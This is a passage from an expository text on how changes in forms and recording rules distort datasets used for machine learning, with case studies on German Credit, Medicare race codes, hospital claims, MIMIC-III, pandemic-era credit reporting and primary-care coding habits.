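Fabris and colleagues use this case to explain *documentation debt*. Programmers use the term *technical debt* for the later repairs that hastily written code will need. In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues applied the idea to training data that are undocumented and have grown too large to document afterwards. Fabris and colleagues extend it to all the datasets that a research field uses, and divide it into *opacity*, where a dataset is poorly documented, and *sparsity*, where good documentation exists but does not reach the people who need it.

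The German Credit dataset was poorly documented until 2019, and since then the information needed to interpret it has been available but scattered. Fabris and colleagues list eight papers from 2020 and 2021 that used sex as a protected attribute, although Grömping had already shown that sex can't be reliably recovered from the data.

Papers published in 2026 continued the practice. *First-See-Then-Design* grouped the marital categories into male and female, which it says allows a clearer analysis of gender disparities. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* also used gender. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* chose sex on the basis of European and German anti-discrimination law. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* treated both sex and foreign-worker status as protected.

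Researchers who know about the dataset's other faults can still miss this one. *Representation Fidelity* (2026) uses German Credit partly because its features have "a clear encoding". It cites Fabris and colleagues for two drawbacks, the age of the data and the surplus of bad loans, and says these matter less for its purpose than for credit scoring.

A researcher can use any two groups to test a mathematical method when the only question is whether the method equalises outcomes between them. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) avoided the difficulty by taking the data from AIF360 and dividing borrowers by age.

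The reply fails when a paper draws conclusions about men and women. *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation* (2026) gave a model of the German data a high fairness score of 0.94, with gender as the protected attribute. The paper suggested that financial characteristics are spread more evenly across demographic groups in credit data than the characteristics that predict income, but the sex field cannot support that conclusion.

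No borrower's loan depended on these papers, which compare methods using half-century-old records. A developer may have chosen a method for a real lender because it did well on German Credit, but the correction to the code table cannot show whether that happened or whether it harmed anyone.

### Race on the Social Security form

Medicare's race codes cover tens of millions of living people, and researchers use them to study who gets care and how well it works. The codes began as answers on form SS-5, the application for a Social Security number. *Identifying the Race or Ethnicity of SSI Recipients* (Scott 1999) traces the form's history at the Social Security Administration (SSA), which issues the numbers and pays state pensions. From the 1930s, people typically filled in the form when they needed a number to start work. Until 1980 the question on race offered only three answers, "White",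 "Negro" and "Other", so applicants of Mexican, Chinese or Navajo descent had no category of their own.

SSA kept each person's paper form in Baltimore until they claimed benefits. It then sent the form to a local office and replaced it with a substitute that had most of the same information but not the race code. When the agency computerised the Baltimore files in the mid-1970s, many people already receiving benefits had no race code in the new database. A separate earnings database still had their codes, but not the dates on which they had answered.

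The dates became important in late 1980, when the government required new categories. SSA kept a single question but changed the answers to White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or Pacific Islander, and American Indian or Alaskan Native. Somebody who chose Hispanic on the new form might have chosen any of the three answers on the old one. Scott examined the records of a benefit programme for people on low incomes and found old and new codes mixed in one field with no dates, so a "White" there could be an answer to either version of the question.

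In 1989 SSA began to issue numbers to newborns using details from their birth certificates. The certificates record race in a section reserved for medical and health use, so the agency does not receive it. In Scott's sample, more than 90% of children born in the years just before the change had a race code by the age of five, compared with little more than half of those born after it. People born in 1989 will turn 65 in 2054, so the share of Medicare enrollees without a code will grow for decades.

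Medicare copied its race codes from SSA. The agency that runs Medicare, now called the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), has tried several times to improve them. In 1994 it used answers from newer SS-5 forms to change the codes of more than 2.5 million people, and it now repeats this update every year. *More Accurate Racial and Ethnic Codes for Medicare Administrative Data* (Eicheldinger and Bonito, 2008) also describes a 1997 postcard survey, sent to nearly 2.2 million people, that led to about 858,000 changes.

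### The Inspector General's comparison

The Office of Inspector General is the internal watchdog of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes CMS. Its report *Inaccuracies in Medicare's Race and Ethnicity Data* (2022) examined the codes of the 66 million people enrolled in Medicare at any time in 2020. For most of them, the information from SSA was still limited to the three categories on the old form.

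To measure the errors, the inspectors needed a more reliable answer for the same people. Nursing homes must regularly assess their residents, and the assessment asks residents for their race and ethnicity. The inspectors took the assessments from 2018 to 2020, which covered about 5 million people, and compared each answer with the code in the enrolment file. They counted two kinds of error:

| Group | Has this code but did not identify this way | Identified this way but lacks the code |
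|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 28% | 13% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 46% | 35% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 17% | 24% |

Nearly half of the people with an American Indian or Alaska Native code did not describe themselves that way. The percentages may differ in Medicare as a whole, because nursing-home residents include a higher proportion of White and Black people, and a caregiver or clinician may answer for a resident who can't.

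*Beyond Black and White* (Grafova and Jarrín, 2020) compared Medicare's race and ethnicity codes with the answers of 4.2 million people who received home health care in 2015, and found that accuracy varied substantially between states. Rutgers' *Medicare's Race, Ethnic Data Often Undercounts Minority Populations, Study Finds* reports that in 24 states, more than 80% of American Indian and Alaska Native enrollees had the wrong code.

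Many people have no usable race code. In the SSA data, 1.5 million Medicare enrollees had an unknown or missing race, and another 1.8 million had the code "Other". An "Other" recorded before 1980 could mean any group that had no box on the form.

### Repairing the codes with surnames

The error rates in the table already reflect a correction to the codes. Eicheldinger and Bonito, of the research institute RTI, developed an algorithm to find Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander people whose codes were wrong. They began with survey answers from 830,728 Medicare enrollees between 2000 and 2002. Of the 43,927 who called themselves Hispanic, Medicare had coded only 12,953 (29.5%) that way. It had coded 60,794 of the 158,735 respondents outside the White group as White. Eicheldinger and Bonito suspected that many of these people were coded as White because the form gave them no better choice.

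The algorithm relies on lists of surnames from the Census Bureau. Each surname comes with the share of households with that name that described themselves as Hispanic. The algorithm assigns a Hispanic code to anyone who meets at least one of these conditions:

- The surname has a share of at least 70%.
- The surname has a share of at least 50% and the first name is on a list of Hispanic first names.
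- The person already has a Hispanic code.
- The person lives in Puerto Rico.
- The person has asked SSA for letters in Spanish.

It then cancels the new code for some people, such as those who asked for the Medicare handbook in English or gave an answer other than Hispanic on the postcard survey. A similar procedure identifies Asian and Pacific Islander people, but it uses Hawaii in place of Puerto Rico and doesn't use language information. When both procedures select the same person, that person is coded as Hispanic. This happened to 433 of the survey respondents, probably because some Filipino surnames appear on both lists.

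The algorithm raised the share of self-described Hispanic people with the right code from 29.5% to 76.6%. For Asian and Pacific Islander people, the share rose from 54.7% to 79.2%. Across all of Medicare, it changed about 2.2 million codes to Hispanic and 336,000 to Asian or Pacific Islander. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that accuracy among nursing-home residents rose by 55 percentage points for Hispanic people and 18 points for Asian and Pacific Islander people. The number of enrollees without a usable code fell from 3.3 million to 2 million.

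Eicheldinger and Bonito's counts imply that false Hispanic codes became more common, although their paper describes the algorithm's other measures of accuracy as virtually unchanged. The share of respondents with a Hispanic code who did not call themselves Hispanic rose from 7% before the repair to about 16% after it. In the nursing homes the figure was 28%, perhaps partly because that population is different.

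Estimates based on surnames also have predictable errors. The algorithm identified a somewhat larger share of men than of women, possibly because women had changed their names on marriage. It can miss immigrants who took a new name and misclassify people from former colonies where the colonisers' surnames are common. It does not improve the codes for American Indians and Alaska Natives, which have the highest error rates. The inspectors consider such estimates potentially suitable for whole populations but problematic for individuals.

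Researchers can still choose between the original field, BENE_RACE_CD, and the repaired one, RTI_RACE_CD. In the SSA data, 3.0% of Medicare enrollees are coded as Hispanic, compared with 8.7% in the repaired field. *A Resource Guide for Using Medicare's Enrollment Race and Ethnicity Data* (2023), from the HHS Office of Inspector General, recommends the repaired field, with a statement of its limits. The office excluded American Indians and Alaska Natives from three of its own studies because it did not trust the codes for these groups.

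### What wrong codes do to a result

The inspectors tested a field and did not test any model that uses it. The damage depends on the use. Suppose that 20% of Hispanic enrollees and 10% of everyone else miss out on some treatment. If 28% of the people with a Hispanic code are not Hispanic, and are otherwise typical, the rate among people with the code is

0.72 × 20% + 0.28 × 10% = 17.2%

An analyst would see a gap of about seven percentage points instead of ten. An equal-treatment audit of a model would understate a real disparity in the same way, so a model that should fail could pass.

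This calculation assumes that people with wrong codes resemble everyone else in their true group, which may not be true. Eicheldinger and Bonito cite earlier warnings that the people Medicare identifies correctly differ in important ways from those it misses. The old records were more likely to identify a Hispanic woman correctly if she had applied for a Social Security number after 1980, and the algorithm was more likely to do so if she asked for letters in Spanish. Age and language can both affect health care, so the measured gap could also be too large. To find out how far a particular model went wrong, a researcher would need its predictions and self-reported race for the same people.

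### Changes since 2022

The inspectors recommended that CMS collect its own data by asking people directly, which the agency had already started to do. From January 2023, enrolment forms for Medicare's private health plans and drug plans had to include optional questions on race and ethnicity. Murray, Cahn and colleagues report in *Race and Ethnicity Data Collection Practices and Challenges* that about 4.3 million people answered them and 3.0 million did not. A blank was poor evidence that somebody had refused to answer. In interviews with people who had not answered, 65% did not remember seeing the form or the questions, and most of these said they would have answered.

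In response to executive orders from the new administration, CMS soon proposed to remove the questions (*Non-substantive Change Request*, 2025), and it took them off the form on 1 January 2026. The National Health Law Program (2025), a public-interest law firm, objected that CMS had skipped the required public comment period. CMS replied that the change was not substantive and so needed no public comment, and that a shorter form reduced the burden on plans and applicants.

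Applicants could still use the old form in the autumn of 2025, but CMS told plans in its *January 2026 Enrollment Form Changes FAQ* to submit the answers on race and ethnicity as "form left blank" or "I choose not to answer". A woman who ticked a box for Mexican that October may therefore appear in Medicare's records as having declined to say. An analyst who hasn't seen the FAQ could conclude that applicants had suddenly become reluctant to answer.

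CMS also removed race and ethnicity from form CMS-2728, the medical report on patients with kidney failure. Talking Points Memo's *The Trump Admin's War on Data Is Compromising Major Health Advancements* dates the removal to June and explains that the government is the main keeper of information on these patients because Medicare covers their treatment at any age. In *Request to Reinstate Race and Ethnicity Data Collection*, the National Kidney Foundation, the American Society of Nephrology and the American Nephrology Nurses Association asked CMS to restore the questions.

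On 11 December 2025 the HHS Office of Inspector General closed three of its four recommendations as unimplemented, including the one to develop a new source of data. The fourth, on standardising the data Medicare collects, remains open. For most new enrollees, Medicare must again rely on what SSA recorded when they applied for a Social Security number, and on an algorithm that uses their surnames.

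## Evidence from changes in forms and reporting rules

When a form or reporting rule changes on a known date, the data can show how much the rule alters the numbers. The people described are practically the same the day before and the day after, so a sudden jump measures the effect of the change. An old code table can show what a stored value meant, but not the size of this effect.

Suppose a hospital form has room for two illnesses, and four patients have one, two, three and four illnesses. The form records 1, 2, 2 and 2, an average of 1.75. A new form with four spaces records an average of 2.5 for the same patients. Recorded illness has risen by 43%, and nobody is any sicker. If k is the old rule and k′ is the new one,

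jump = E_k′[Y] − E_k[Y]

while the average of Y*, the true quantity, stays where it was. The jump therefore equals the change in the measurement gap, but it does not give the size of the gap under either rule. If doctors had failed to diagnose some of these patients' illnesses, both forms would undercount, and the jump would not reveal by how much.

The inference fails if something else happened on the same date, or if people changed their behaviour because of the new rule. A gradual rollout also weakens it, because real trends can mix with the effect of the rule. Researchers can check for these problems with a series that the rule doesn't affect. If the new records are more detailed than the old ones, they can also apply the old rule to the new records and compare two descriptions of the same people. Auditors can use known change dates as a routine test, and the same reasoning applies when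 a laboratory switches to a race-free clinical formula.

Four changes in American records show how large such jumps can be. Researchers measured the effect on the accuracy of machine-learning models in only one of them, a hospital's switch to new software. Two others, in insurance claims, show an artefact in the data. The fourth changed people's credit scores, which are themselves a model's output, but the studies of it did not test how well the scores predicted default.

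### More room for diagnoses on Medicare claims

Until the end of 2010, the electronic claim that most hospitals sent to Medicare had room for nine diagnoses, plus a tenth space for the external cause of an injury. A new version of the format had room for 25, and most hospitals adopted it in January 2011. Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019) describe the effect in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions*. In November 2010, 81% of the admissions they examined had nine or ten diagnoses. Two months later only 15% did, and 70% had eleven or more. The share with eight or fewer barely changed, as expected if the old format had been cutting long lists short. A count of nine on an old claim therefore in effect meant "nine or more".

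The longer lists made patients look sicker. *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity* grouped the secondary diagnoses on each claim into broader conditions. On 1 January 2011, the average number of conditions per claim jumped 18.4%, from about 1.9 to 2.2.

At nearly the same time, in March 2010, Congress created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, which penalises hospitals if too many of their patients return within 30 days. It initially covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, and the penalties started in October 2012. Between those two dates, risk-adjusted readmission rates fell quickly, and many researchers credited the programme.

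Ody and colleagues calculated the risk-adjusted rate for each month as

adjusted rate = long-run average rate × (actual rate that month / predicted rate that month)

A logistic regression predicts the rate from the patients' ages, sexes and diagnoses over the previous year. Suppose 20% of patients return in December and 20% in January, and the long-run average is also 20%. If longer lists of diagnoses raise the predicted rate from 20% to 21%, the adjusted rate falls from 20% to about 19%. Hospitals then appear to have improved, even though the same share of patients returned.

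To measure this effect, Ody and colleagues applied the old rule to the new claims. For about 7 million admissions between 2007 and 2014, they calculated each patient's risk twice, once from every diagnosis and once from only the first nine on each claim. The two versions of the adjusted rate were practically identical until December 2010 and separated over the next few months. The adjusted rate fell 1.04 percentage points a year faster after March 2010 than before when they used every diagnosis, but only 0.54 points a year faster when they used the first nine, so the apparent effect was 48% smaller.

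Earlier researchers had noticed the rise in risk scores, and one possible reason was that hospitals were coding more aggressively. Ody and colleagues thought a form with room for more codes was a more natural explanation than sicker patients or manipulation, because the change happened within two months and only among claims that had previously filled all the available space.

The form does not explain the remaining 0.54 points. But readmissions for the same three conditions fell about as fast at hospitals outside the programme. Readmissions for other conditions at the participating hospitals fell by a similar percentage of their starting rate. Ody and colleagues conclude that the programme either had no effect or reduced readmissions across the whole system by roughly half as much as earlier studies had suggested.

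Other researchers dispute that the extra codes distort readmission rates at all. In *Isolating Effects of Medicare Code Slot Expansion on Longitudinal Risk Assessment*, Khera, Altaf and colleagues (2019) examined 4.8 million hospital stays. Some of them had helped develop Medicare's official readmission measures. They took the weight of each diagnosis from 2008 claims and followed patients' predicted risk through 2012. When they used hospital claims alone, the extra codes raised the predicted risk of readmission. The effect disappeared when they added all outpatient claims and doctors' separate bills, as the official measures do. A diagnosis that didn't fit on the hospital's claim had probably appeared on another bill. Khera and colleagues object that Ody's team did not use the full set of outpatient claims.

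They also report that the extra codes lowered the predicted risk of death when they used hospital claims alone. In a model with fixed weights, additional diagnoses can lower the prediction only if some of them have negative weights, as asthma did in the pneumonia model.

In *Association Between Diagnosis Code Expansion and Changes in 30-Day Risk-Adjusted Outcomes* (2021), Gilstrap, Wadhera and colleagues studied about 2.2 million hospital stays for heart attacks and heart failure. Heart-attack patients in 2011 had an average of 4.0 recorded conditions when the researchers counted only the first nine codes on hospital claims, and 4.4 when they counted every code. With outpatient claims included, the averages were 6.2 and 6.4. Counting every code changed adjusted readmission rates by less than 0.2 percentage points and did not significantly affect their trends. Gilstrap and colleagues advise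 researchers to consider a nine-code limit when they count conditions, but see no need for one when they estimate readmission rates.

One of the two methods behind this advice was unlikely to reveal a national artefact. Medicare's official method divides each hospital's predicted readmissions by its expected readmissions, then multiplies the ratio by the country's unadjusted rate for that year. If patients everywhere look sicker, the ratios hardly change, and the unadjusted rate doesn't depend on diagnoses. The other method, an ordinary logistic regression, is a fairer test, and its result conflicts with that of Ody and colleagues. Gilstrap and colleagues suggest that outpatient data reduce the problem, but Ody's team also used outpatient claims and still found that the two versions diverged by about half a point a year.

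The size of the effect on readmission rates is therefore unsettled, but the studies all show that the new format increased the number of recorded illnesses. A model that uses this number as a feature would be the most vulnerable to the change. If it had been trained on claims from 2010, few of its training examples would have had more than ten diagnoses, but such claims would have been common in 2011.

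Cutting every list to nine codes makes the years comparable but discards information. The first nine may not be the most medically important. Gilstrap and colleagues point out that coders typically order diagnoses by their likely effect on payment. Ody and colleagues, however, found that hospitals put the diagnoses with the greatest effect on risk scores near the top both before and after the change. A developer who is unsure can compare a model's predictions from the full and shortened lists.

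### The removal of substance-use claims

The wider claim form added information to the records, but a privacy rule removed some. US regulations restrict the disclosure of records about treatment for alcohol or drug use. In The Incidental Economist's *CMS's statement about data withholding*, CMS says that 2013 guidance on these regulations from another federal agency, the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), told it not to release research files containing such information without the patients' consent.

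CMS therefore withheld claims related to substance use from the files it gave researchers on Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Because CMS withheld whole claims, the other diagnoses on them disappeared too. If a hospital treated a patient for hepatitis C and also recorded a heroin addiction, researchers saw no record of the stay.

Kathryn Rough and colleagues measured the result in Medicaid data from 2000 to 2010, a total of 63 million inpatient claims and 13.6 billion outpatient claims, according to The Hospitalist. They chose six conditions that often accompany substance use. HealthDay (2016) reports how far the recorded rate of each one fell among hospital inpatients in 2007, the first year that lacked the withheld claims:

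| Condition | Fall in recorded inpatient diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Hepatitis C | 56.7% |
| Tobacco use | 51.3% |
| Cirrhosis | 48.9% |
| Depression | 38.4% |
| Anxiety | 26.6% |
| HIV | 24.0% |

These are statistical estimates of the sudden drop. The raw rate of HIV diagnoses fell further, from 2,076 per 100,000 people in Medicaid in 2006 to 1,254 in 2007, as Bagley notes in *If you care about research, you should care about federal data suppression*.

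Rough and colleagues also examined type 2 diabetes, stroke, high blood pressure and kidney disease, which have little to do with substance use. Diagnoses of these conditions showed no comparable break in 2007, though they should have fallen too if Medicaid had simply lost many of its patients or claims. Outpatient diagnoses of the six related conditions fell less than inpatient ones, and only the outpatient fall for anxiety was statistically significant. The outpatient falls may have been smaller because a person with a chronic illness makes many outpatient visits, and some of the claims for them contain nothing about substance use.

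The break appears in the 2007 data, but the guidance came in 2013. CMS applied the new rule to old records, and 2007 was the first year of Medicaid data it filtered. An analyst who looked for a change in medical practice or privacy policy in 2007 would not find the cause.

A deleted claim is harder to notice than an empty field because it leaves no row in the data. In the blood-test example, a model could at least learn from the blank. The missing claims also belong disproportionately to particular patients and places. Rough and colleagues warn, in a passage Bagley quotes, that a hospital that often admits people with addictions would have an artificially low readmission rate and so appear to perform better than it did. A model trained on the same files could learn that these patients need less hospital care than they do. Rough and colleagues counted diagnoses and did not train a model, so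 the size of that error is unknown.

In the last days of the Obama administration, SAMHSA adopted a rule to restore the data. The Trump administration initially put the rule on hold, but it took effect on 21 March 2017, according to The Incidental Economist, a health-policy blog. Chief Healthcare Executive's *Medicare Substance Abuse Data Redacted for 4 Years, Fueling Flawed Research* dates the gap in Medicare data from 2013 to mid-2017, a period that included crucial years of the opioid epidemic.

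The new rule permitted CMS to release complete files but did not add the missing claims to copies researchers already had. The Incidental Economist said it was unclear how quickly researchers could get replacements, and warned that the rule appeared to leave all-payer claims databases, which combine claims from many insurers, with no way to receive records about substance use. Anyone who trains a model today on a Medicaid file obtained in 2015 may still be missing the withheld claims.

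### A hospital's new record system

The best evidence of how a rule change affects machine-learning models comes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Its intensive-care records from 2001 to 2012 make up most of MIMIC-III, a public database that researchers often use to develop and compare medical models. To protect privacy, the people who prepared the data shifted each patient's dates by a random amount, into the years 2100 to 2200. Because users couldn't tell which patients came first, they split the records at random into training and test data.

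Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) obtained permission to see the real years of the patient records for *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*. This let them train models on earlier patients and test them on later ones, as a hospital would have to do in practice. They could also study the effect of the hospital's 2008 change of record software from Philips CareVue to MetaVision. The new system gave measurements new item numbers. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045.

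The researchers used data from the first intensive care stays of 21,877 patients. Their models used the first 24 hours of data to predict whether a patient would die in the unit and, as a separate task, whether the patient would stay longer than three days. For each of the 181 types of laboratory result and vital sign in the data, the models received the latest value, whether anyone had measured it that hour, and the time since the last measurement.

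After the switch, item 211 was empty for every new patient. A model trained on earlier records therefore received the same heart rate input for these patients as for someone whose heart rate nobody had taken. Nurses were still measuring heart rates, but the values were now in item 220045. That item had been empty throughout the training data, so the model had learned nothing about it.

Nestor and colleagues then tried a repair. Using medical knowledge, they sorted the 181 items into 68 groups, converted the values to common units and averaged them. One group contained both heart-rate items. Another combined blood sugar from a finger prick with blood sugar from two laboratory tests. They tested four types of model with the original items and with the groups:

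| Model | Average AUROC, original items | Average AUROC, grouped items | Largest drop, original items | Largest drop, grouped items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

These results are for predicting death. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, while LSTM and GRU-D are neural networks for sequential data. The largest drop is a model's AUROC in 2003, the first test year, minus its AUROC in its worst later year. A drop of 0.29 would take a model from a good AUROC of 0.85 to 0.56, which is close to guessing. For length of stay, grouping reduced the random forest's largest drop from 0.10 to 0.03.

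Both versions described the same patients, treatment and outcomes, so the random forest's extra loss with the original items came from how the data represented the measurements. The 0.06 loss that remained after grouping may reflect real changes in patients and care, as well as differences between the two systems that grouping did not remove.

The researchers retrained the models in the table every year on all earlier records. Most models that used the original items still did not recover quickly after 2008. GRU-D, which has a built-in way of handling missing values, began to recover after about two years of new data. In the blood-test example, retraining on records from after the change solved the problem. At this hospital, each new training set still contained all the records from the old system, which may have slowed the recovery.

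A random split would have hidden much of the failure. When Nestor and colleagues mixed the years together, the random forest with the original items reached an AUROC of 0.82, compared with an average of 0.76 on future patients. The mixed training data included some records from the new system, so the model could learn both sets of item numbers. With grouped items, the AUROC was 0.86 on the random split and 0.85 on future patients.

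Merging categories usually loses information. Finger-prick and laboratory tests of blood sugar differ in accuracy, but a model using the merged category can't distinguish them. In this case the loss was worth accepting because every model's average AUROC rose.

Two automatic methods worked less well than the manual grouping. The researchers tried a standard mathematical technique that compresses many columns into fewer, and it did worse than leaving the items unchanged. They also used a program to match items by looking up their written names in a medical vocabulary. This helped logistic regression and GRU-D to some extent, but the performance of the random forest and the LSTM did not recover. The manual grouping was specific to this database, however, so another hospital would need experts to make its own.

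The study covers one hospital and two predictions, and no doctor used the models to treat patients. All four models also received measurements as numbered columns. A model that reads the words "heart rate" instead of an item number might fail differently, so the figures may not apply to it.

### Paused loans that counted as current

The hospital's measurements kept their meaning under new numbers, but in American credit files, pandemic relief changed the meaning of the word "current". In March 2020 Congress passed the CARES Act, which allowed people with federally backed mortgages to pause their payments for up to a year. It also automatically paused payments on student loans held by the Department of Education. Lenders can ordinarily report a loan with paused payments (a loan in *forbearance*) as past due. The Act required them to report it as current if the borrower had been up to date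 before the pause. Goodman, Li and colleagues (2021), of the Federal Reserve Board, report in *Developments in the Credit Score Distribution over 2020* that some loans that were already late also appear to have become "current".

Credit scores rose in 2020 even though unemployment reached 14.8% that April. Kowalik, Liu and Wang (2021) found in *Credit Scores Since the COVID-19 Outbreak* that the average household score, which had been steady at around 712, rose by seven points between March and September. Households with the lowest scores gained the most.

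Economists within the Federal Reserve System disagree about what caused the acceleration. Goodman and colleagues attribute it largely to forbearance. Among the quarter of borrowers with the lowest scores, recorded late payments fell for every kind of debt, but they fell most for mortgages and student loans, where the law required lenders to offer relief.

Kowalik and colleagues at the Boston Fed give more weight to *credit card utilisation*, the share of their card limits that people have borrowed. They found that a fall of 10 percentage points in utilisation was associated with a rise of about nine points in the credit score. They estimate that lower utilisation explains 30 to 45% of the increase in scores in the second quarter of 2020. This part of the increase reflected a real, though perhaps temporary, improvement in household finances. People owed less on their cards because lockdowns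 limited their spending and government payments helped them repay.

Forbearance did protect the scores of households that stopped paying. In 2019, missing a quarter's mortgage payments lowered a household's score by 11 to 14 points, but in 2020 it changed the score by only about one point. Kowalik and colleagues argue that this protection had little effect on the average score, because fewer than 2% of households were in mortgage forbearance and not paying. If each of those households had lost 13 points, the average would still have risen by 4.1 points between March and June, instead of 4.4.

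That calculation probably understates the effect of the reporting rule. It leaves out student loans, which the government paused automatically. It also covers only households that were up to date on their mortgages before the pandemic, so it misses people whose late loans became "current".

The 13-point penalty may also be too small. *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025), an article on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, estimates that a newly reported student-loan delinquency of 90 days or more between 2016 and 2019 lowered scores by an average of 87 points for borrowers who started below 620 and 171 points for those who started at 760 or above. With a penalty of 87 points, forbearance would account for 1.7 of the 4.4 points in the Boston calculation. The comparison is rough because the loans are different and Kowalik and colleagues average the scores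 of two people in a household.

Student loans show the reporting effect more clearly because the government relabelled two groups of borrowers at different times. In 2020 it marked loans that were late, but not yet in default, as current. Liberty Street Economics reports that these borrowers' median score rose from 501 to 575 within a year. Borrowers already in default lived through the same lockdowns and relief payments, but their loans stayed marked as in default, and their scores rose only gradually. In late 2022 a programme called Fresh Start marked their loans as current, and their median score rose from 564 to 608 between early 2022 and early 2023.

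Each group's score jumped at about the time its own label changed, which is strong evidence that the label change caused the jump. Some of the 74-point rise in 2020 may still be real, since many people were also paying down credit card debt.

While payments were paused, "current" was true but uninformative, because no payments were due. After payments resumed, it became misleading, because the Department of Education did not report missed payments to the credit bureaus during an "on-ramp" period that lasted until the end of September 2024. When a loan was more than 90 days late, the department reset it to current.

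The New York Fed's researchers estimated what the credit files were missing by combining them with the department's figures. By the end of the on-ramp, borrowers were at least 30 days behind on 15.6% of student debt, compared with about 14% in 2019. The 15.6% came to more than $250 billion, owed by 9.7 million people.

The missed payments reached the credit files in early 2025. Haughwout, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* that the recorded delinquency rate for student loans rose from below 1% to nearly 8% in one quarter. The department's figures show that many borrowers had been behind for months, but an analyst who had only the credit files might have concluded that millions had suddenly run into trouble that winter. By early 2026 the share of student debt past due was just over 10%, close to its pre-pandemic level,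 according to Liberty Street Economics' *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (2026).

All these studies use the Equifax Risk Score, a model that predicts whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within two years. The reporting rule removed late payments from the history that the model uses, as well as some of the later defaults that a developer would use as labels to train or test a new version. Goodman and colleagues warned in 2021 that recent payment history had probably become a less reliable sign of risk. But the Federal Reserve studies tracked the scores without comparing them with later defaults, so they don't show how much accuracy the model lost.

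Lenders seem not to have fully trusted the higher credit scores of 2020. Goodman and colleagues found that applicants in the lowest-scoring quarter became less likely to obtain new credit early in the pandemic, although banks were also tightening their standards for other reasons.

Many people affected by the later gap in reporting had better scores. CBS News reports that 2.4 million of the borrowers whose delinquencies appeared in early 2025 had previously scored above 620, high enough to qualify for car loans, mortgages and credit cards. A lender that checked one of their files in late 2024 could have found a good score and a student loan marked "current", even if the borrower had not paid for months.

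## Evidence from routine records and deployed models

Most recording rules don't change on a date that allows a before-and-after comparison, so researchers usually have to look for the rules' influence in ordinary records. They can separate facts about a person, such as a test result, from traces of the institution's activity, such as the time a test was ordered, and compare how well each predicts an outcome. They can also take a model that hospitals or lenders already use and measure how much accuracy it loses without those traces.

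### What a test order reveals

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, compared laboratory test results with the orders for those tests, using records of all 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals over one year in 2005 and 2006. Even without considering the result, whether a test had been ordered had a statistically significant association with survival three years later for 233 of 272 common tests (86%).

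They then compared the result with the timing of the order (the hour, the day of the week and how often staff repeated the test). For 118 of 174 tests (68%), the timing predicted survival more accurately than the result did.

The 86% is less striking than it sounds, because with almost 670,000 patients even a tiny difference in survival is statistically significant. The comparison with timing is better evidence because it compares two predictors of the same outcome. A plausible explanation is that the timing reflects part of a doctor's judgement. A blood count taken on a weekday morning is often part of a routine check-up, while one taken at three in the morning usually means that somebody was worried. The reason for that worry may not be in the record, such as how the patient looked.

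The timing therefore reflects the patient as well as the hospital. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) found that sicker patients had more data in their records. They compared the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics with a standard rating of each patient's health, in which class 1 means healthy and higher classes mean sicker. Patients in class 4, who have a severe, life-threatening disease, had laboratory results on about five times as many days as patients in class 1, and medication orders on almost seven times as many.

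Many careful researchers exclude patients with too little data so that they can work with complete records. This removes healthy people more often than ill ones, so a model trained on the remaining records learns from an unusually sick group.

### Payment and habit in English general practice

How general practices are paid can also affect how often they record a code. Practices in England receive most of their money as a fixed amount per registered patient. About 10% comes from the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF), which since 2004 has paid practices for meeting targets on a set of chronic conditions, including regular reviews of patients who have them.

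Beaney, Clarke and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying potential biases in code sequences in primary care electronic healthcare records*, counted how often practices re-entered a diagnosis after first recording it. They followed 3.1 million adults newly diagnosed with at least one of 208 long-term conditions between 2015 and 2019. Conditions in the payment scheme generated an average of 1.03 further codes a year, compared with 0.32 for other conditions.

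Payment may not explain the whole difference. The scheme covers illnesses such as diabetes that need regular attention anyway, and a practice that reviews its patients every year to be paid does see them more often. Beaney and colleagues could not tell whether more codes meant more care or more thorough record keeping.

Differences between practices are easier to attribute to habit. Practices that often repeated codes for conditions in the scheme also tended to repeat codes for conditions outside it, with a correlation of 0.88. Most of the variation between practices remained after adjustment for patients' age, sex, ethnicity and local deprivation. Two people with the same illness could therefore have records of very different lengths if they were registered with different practices.

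People in poorer areas had more codes, but much of this difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the number of consultations. Conditions diagnosed in 2019 generated 21% fewer codes in their second year than conditions diagnosed in 2015, a drop that reflects the pandemic rather than milder illness.

These counts matter to developers who train models on whole medical histories. Beaney and colleagues explain that researchers increasingly use methods from language processing, treating the codes in a patient's record like the words in a document. A language model learns from how often words occur and what follows them. A health model built the same way could associate a repeated code with severe or active disease, even when the repetition partly reflects a payment scheme or a conscientious receptionist.

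Shmatko and colleagues (2025) trained Delphi-2M, a prominent model in this family, on the disease histories of about 400,000 volunteers in UK Biobank, a British health study, to predict the rates of more than 1,000 diseases. They reported that it had learned biases from its training data as well as real links between diseases.

A developer can avoid repetition by using only the first code for each disease. That doesn't help with people whose disease was never recorded, or whose practice recorded it years late. Beaney and colleagues only counted codes, so it remains unclear how far coding habits shift such a model's predictions. They recommend that developers adjust for the known influences or test whether results change without them.

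### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals use software to detect it. Because no single test confirms sepsis, anyone training or checking this software must first work out from the records who had it and when.

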